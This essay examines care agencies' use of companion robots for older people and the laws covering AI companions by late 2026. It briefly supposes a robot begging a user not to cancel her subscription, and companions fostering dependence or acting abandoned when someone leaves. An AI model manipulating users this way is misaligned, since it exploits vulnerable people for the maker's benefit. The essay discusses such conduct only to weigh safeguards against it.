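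One could object that this wastes a carer's time while other people wait for help. The agency could respond by keeping the visits the same length but having the carer take Rosa for a short walk instead of watching her swallow tablets. But then it would save no money. At Washington State's rates it would pay about $3,900 a year for the visits and another $720 for the robot, and its finance department might ask why it was buying the robot at all. A strict rule would therefore probably mean fewer free robots. That seems acceptable, because an agency that loses interest under those terms mainly wanted the robot in order to cut care.

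The rule would be awkward in Washington, where Medicaid can pay for the robot partly because it substitutes for human help. A narrower version might fit better. The state could promise not to cut anyone's hours during the first year with a robot, and to cut them afterwards only if the client agrees in writing. If the robot broke down, the state would restore any lost hours the same day, without a new assessment. Introducing the promise in some counties first would show whether it works.

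#### A real choice

Agencies could also let people choose between a robot and time with a carer at the same cost. In Washington the choice would be between ElliQ and about 19 minutes a week with an agency carer. Rosa can choose freely only if a carer is available, she knows how the robot will affect her other care hours, and she can change her mind.

The agency should record whether people choose a robot or a carer, and where they live. Suppose 90% choose the robot in counties where finding a carer takes months, and 40% in counties where it takes a week. Many people in the first group would then be choosing the robot because they can't get a carer, rather than because they prefer it.

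#### Review by a person

Regular reviews would target dependence and displacement, and would help people whose condition changes. Someone with early dementia may enjoy a robot now and be frightened of it in two years. A case manager could visit after three months and then every year, switch the robot off, and ask the user whom they saw last week, what happens when the robot fails, and whether they have tried to use it less. The robot couldn't do these reviews itself, because few people would tell it that they use it too much.

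Two one-hour visits at Washington's agency rate would cost about $86, adding 12% to the yearly cost of the robot. The greater danger is that users would see the visit as an inspection and say whatever lets them keep the robot. The reviewer should be able to offer help, such as a lift to a lunch club or a quieter setting, and should remove a robot only if the user wants that or the robot is clearly distressing them.

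#### Endings

Some programmes lend robots and some will close, so agencies should plan for the end of a loan when it starts. Rosa would know the end date from the start, the robot would approach her less often in the last weeks, and someone would ring her after it had gone. Knox and colleagues suggest that a happy story about the robot's departure might also help. They point out that some well-cared-for Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left without dying.

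Such a story would be largely true for ElliQ, because Intuition Robotics resets returned robots and sends them to other people. A case manager could tell Rosa that her robot was going to keep somebody else company and would remember nothing she had said. This might make a few sad days easier. It would have done little for the woman in the Osaka study who screamed more after RoBoHoN left. The agency should be able to extend the loan indefinitely for someone like her.

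Money held in reserve would help when a programme loses its funding. Six more months of subscriptions for New York's 750 or so ElliQ users would cost, at the list price,

750 × 6 × $59 = $265,500

or about a fifth of what the state spent on the two-year rollout. That would give users and their families time to find another source of money or to get used to the idea.

The reserve alone wouldn't help if the maker went out of business, since there would be no subscription left to pay for. The purchase contract could also require the company to deposit its software with an independent third party, which would release it if the company closed. The reserve could then pay technicians to set up the software in people's homes, whereas Moxie's owners had to manage with a forum and a video.

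#### Evidence as a condition of purchase

An agency could withhold the last tenth of the price until independent researchers have received the robots' usage logs, a list of returned robots, and survey results with the number of people who answered. Under such a contract, researchers would have had the response rate behind New York's claim of a 95% reduction in loneliness.

The contract could also provide for data on users' incomes, so that researchers can calculate a concentration index. Case managers often know users' incomes already because many programmes have an income limit, so the agency could give researchers income bands without asking users for more information or sharing the data with the maker. Agencies may resist, because an official who has announced a success has little to gain from checking it.

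### Which laws apply in December 2026

Several laws now cover AI companions, though lawmakers wrote most of them with phone apps in mind:

| Law | In force | Does it cover a robot? | Main protection for an adult user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Since February 2025 | Yes, if it uses AI | No manipulation, or exploitation of vulnerability, that causes significant harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since August 2026 | Yes, if it uses AI | Notice that it is AI, unless this is obvious |
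| New York companion law | Since November 2025 | Yes, if it meets three conditions | Suicide protocol, daily notice |
| California SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Probably, if it can sustain a relationship | Suicide protocol, notice if it could pass for human |
| China's interim measures | Since July 2026 | Probably, if it offers lasting emotional contact | No inducing dependence, easy exit, guidance for older users |
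| New York law on minors | From January 2027 | Probably | None |
| New York chatbot toy ban | From February 2027 | Children's toys only | None |

#### The European Union

The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes software built into a product. A robot with a language model therefore falls under the Act, while a toy cat that purrs when someone strokes it almost certainly doesn't. Article 5 bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Companies that violate these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

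Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If a robot begged Rosa not to cancel its subscription and she went without heating to keep it, that could well be illegal. If she slowly drifted away from her friends because the robot was pleasant company, a regulator would struggle to show that the maker had exploited her, although the Act's preamble recognises harm that accumulates over time.

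The words "economic situation" don't fit two-tier care well, because a council that replaces a poor woman's visits with a robot has made a decision about her without distorting her behaviour. Another part of the Act is more relevant. It classes AI that public authorities use to grant or reduce essential benefits and services as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. If a council used a robot's estimates of how well Rosa was coping to set her care hours, those duties should apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them until December 2027.

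Article 50 requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person, as it usually is with a talking lamp. The duty would matter more for a service like BOCCO emo if a language model replaced the staff who write its replies. According to 段 and colleagues, some members of the European Parliament want to class AI companions themselves as high-risk, and Italy's data protection authority has fined the chatbot Replika €5 million.

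#### California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that converse in natural language, give adaptive, human-like responses, and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. Its exemption for voice devices covers only stand-alone speakers with voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to stir the user's emotions. A smart speaker that sets timers would be exempt. The companion robot ElliQ almost certainly wouldn't be, because it remembers its user, asks how she slept and keeps her company. Lawyers at ZwillGen likewise conclude that the law applies to any AI system capable of serving a user's social or emotional needs.

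Even when the law covers a companion robot, it changes little for an older Californian. The operator must have and publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service. It must also tell users that the companion is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. A woman with dementia might believe her robot is alive, but the operator does not have to correct her because a reasonable person would not believe it. The operator must give reminders to take a break every three hours only to users it knows are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

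Shi and colleagues criticise the law for targeting single interactions when the damage to relationships may build up over months. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed another California law, which limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

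#### New York

New York's law has no exemption for physical devices, but its definition of an AI companion is narrower than California's. New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers only systems that remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask emotional questions without prompting, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that California's definition mentions neither memory nor unprompted questions. ElliQ seems to meet all three of New York's conditions. A robot that waited for its user to speak would not, so a company could avoid the law by designing its robot that way, which might be good for some users anyway.

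New York's AI companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Under the full text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), operators must have a procedure for detecting and responding to talk of suicide. They must also tell users, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and every three hours while the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

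People with companion robots will hardly ever hear the three-hour notice. ElliQ's users in New York spend about 23 minutes a day with it, in dozens of short exchanges, so the average user would need almost eight days to build up three hours. Someone who depended on ElliQ but spoke to it for a minute at a time would never hear the notice. Rules based on long sessions suit teenagers on phones much better than older people with robots at home.

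#### China

China is the only one of these places with a general rule against making adults emotionally dependent. Its interim measures cover AI services that imitate a person's character and style of communication and offer the public ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater excessively to users in ways that induce dependence or damage their real relationships, and may not design a service to replace social contact. They must warn users who show signs of excessive dependence. They must also let users leave as soon as they ask, including by voice, and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. Companion robots need a similar rule for when a user says goodbye.

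The measures on emotional interaction apply to the service, whatever device delivers it, and 段 and colleagues expect companion robots to fall under several sets of rules. A lifelike robot for older people might need to comply with both the measures and separate safety standards for robots, and undergo a review by outside ethics experts. They don't think a body necessarily makes emotional dependence worse, since voice or text alone may leave more to the user's imagination. They are more concerned about collisions and constant sensing in the home.

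The measures have a separate provision for older users, which requires companies to guide them in healthy use, display the risks prominently and respond promptly when they ask for help. Article 6 in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures (2026) also encourages providers to expand into companionship for older people. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes an earlier draft that would have barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives. The final version keeps a ban on virtual relatives only for minors. Under the draft, a robot doll like South Korea's Hyodol, which plays a grandchild, might have been illegal.

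Enforcement may be weak. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that the compulsory safety assessment has no category for emotional dependence. The reminder after every two hours of continuous use has the same flaw as New York's. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although regulators can also suspend a service. Providers must announce a closure in advance where they can, but the measures set no minimum notice period.

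#### Children and toys

American lawmakers have been stricter about children. In October 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, starting on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The banned features include flattery, unprompted questions about the user's feelings, and the use of personal matters that the child mentioned more than 12 hours earlier, according to the bill's text from the New York State Senate. A robot like Moxie, which existed to talk with children about their feelings, could hardly work under those rules. Laws in Oregon and Washington State, which also take effect in January, stop companions from acting abandoned when a minor leaves (Just Security), but adults get no such protection.

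In November Hochul also signed a five-year ban on chatbot toys, some of which she accused of "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026). Examples include talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots (TechSpot, *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots*, 2026). The ban starts on 22 February 2027, according to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026).

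New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) forbids making or selling a children's toy that contains an AI companion, using the three-part definition from the state's companion law. A toy bear that chats but forgets everything between conversations may therefore still be legal. Robots for adults are also still legal, even if they look like dolls. By June 2026, the California Senate had passed a similar bill, another had been introduced in Congress, and a Maryland bill had failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

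#### What these laws don't cover

None of these laws gives anyone a right to a robot, requires robots to work in Spanish or Cantonese, limits subscription prices, or requires a robot to keep working after its maker closes. Apart from the EU's postponed rules on public benefits, none deals with care hours. A robot could comply with all of them while an agency used it as a reason to cut Rosa's visits. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to change the rules for Medicaid and other care programmes, because the agency makes that decision and it has little to do with how the robot talks.

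#### Standards

Two voluntary standards fill some of the gaps. ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, mainly machines that move around, carry people or physically assist them. It deals largely with physical hazards such as collisions, so it is relevant to a humanoid like NEO but hardly to a talking lamp. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, covers hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and addiction to a robot. It is only advisory, but an agency could make compliance a condition of purchase.

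### What the safeguards would cost

#### Treating adults like children

Most people who have lived with a companion robot seem to like it, and they could reasonably resent officials who try to protect them from it. Whether a safeguard is paternalistic depends largely on whom it restricts. A ban on robots pleading with users who try to end a conversation restricts the company, and takes nothing from Rosa that she is likely to miss. A limit of one hour's conversation a day would restrict Rosa. New York's legally required daily notice falls in between, because it takes only a few seconds but she can't decline it. Someone who has just lost her husband may not want to be reminded every morning that she isn't talking to a person.

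Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what a person wants now and serving what she wants on reflection. Their example is giving a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit. Letting users set their own limits would respect both. When the robot arrives, Rosa could set it to stay quiet on Tuesdays, when her friends meet, even if she later feels like staying in. She could change the setting, though perhaps only from the following week. This wouldn't work for someone who can no longer foresee her own wishes, so a relative or case manager would have to choose for her.

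Conditions on free robots also raise a fairness problem. A rich woman who buys a LOVOT has no case manager asking whom she saw last week. If reviews were compulsory, only people on public programmes would have to report on their social lives to keep a robot. Agencies should therefore offer review visits but let people refuse them, even though those who refuse may include some of the most dependent.

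#### Higher prices

Companies would pass on some of the cost of complying with the rules, and robot makers have few customers to spread it across. Suppose legal advice, audits and reports cost $300,000 a year. That is 3 cents per user for an app with 10 million users, but $150 per user for a robot company with 2,000, about a fifth of what ElliQ costs now. Higher prices would mostly exclude people with the least money, so a rule meant to protect vulnerable users could widen the gap in access.

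Exempting small companies would keep prices down, but they are also the most likely to fail and leave users with robots that no longer work. China's approach to ethics reviews seems more sensible. According to 段 and colleagues, small firms there can use outside review centres instead of setting up their own committees, and a company can skip the expert review if another approval process has already covered the ethics.

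#### Fewer products

Rules against dependence can also cause harm if they lead companies to withdraw companions that people already use, as happened to chatbot users in China in July 2026. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, shut down the personas that users had built around the day the measures took effect, ten days after announcing the change. Just Security reports that some users mourned personas modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved. The measures did not require the shutdowns, but their term "sustained emotional interaction" was vague, and removing the personas was the safest way to comply. Many smaller apps carried on, so users who looked for a replacement may have ended up with less careful companies.

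A robot maker that faced a vague rule might do the same. Lawmakers could reduce the damage by defining forbidden behaviour precisely, as the rule on goodbyes does, and by applying new restrictions to new customers first. People who already had a robot could keep it for a year or two while the company adapted it. New York's toy ban similarly covers making and selling toys but not owning them. But a toy company that lost its sales in the state might still switch off its servers, and the law wouldn't stop it.

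Businesses object that such laws are too broad. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill on minors would effectively keep them from essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Toy Association opposes moratoriums and would rather study the toys first. A pause seems easier to justify for toys than for adults' robots, because a four-year-old can't weigh the risks and has other things to play with. But the association has a point about research, because the ban expires in 2032 and doesn't require anyone to study how talking toys affect children before then.
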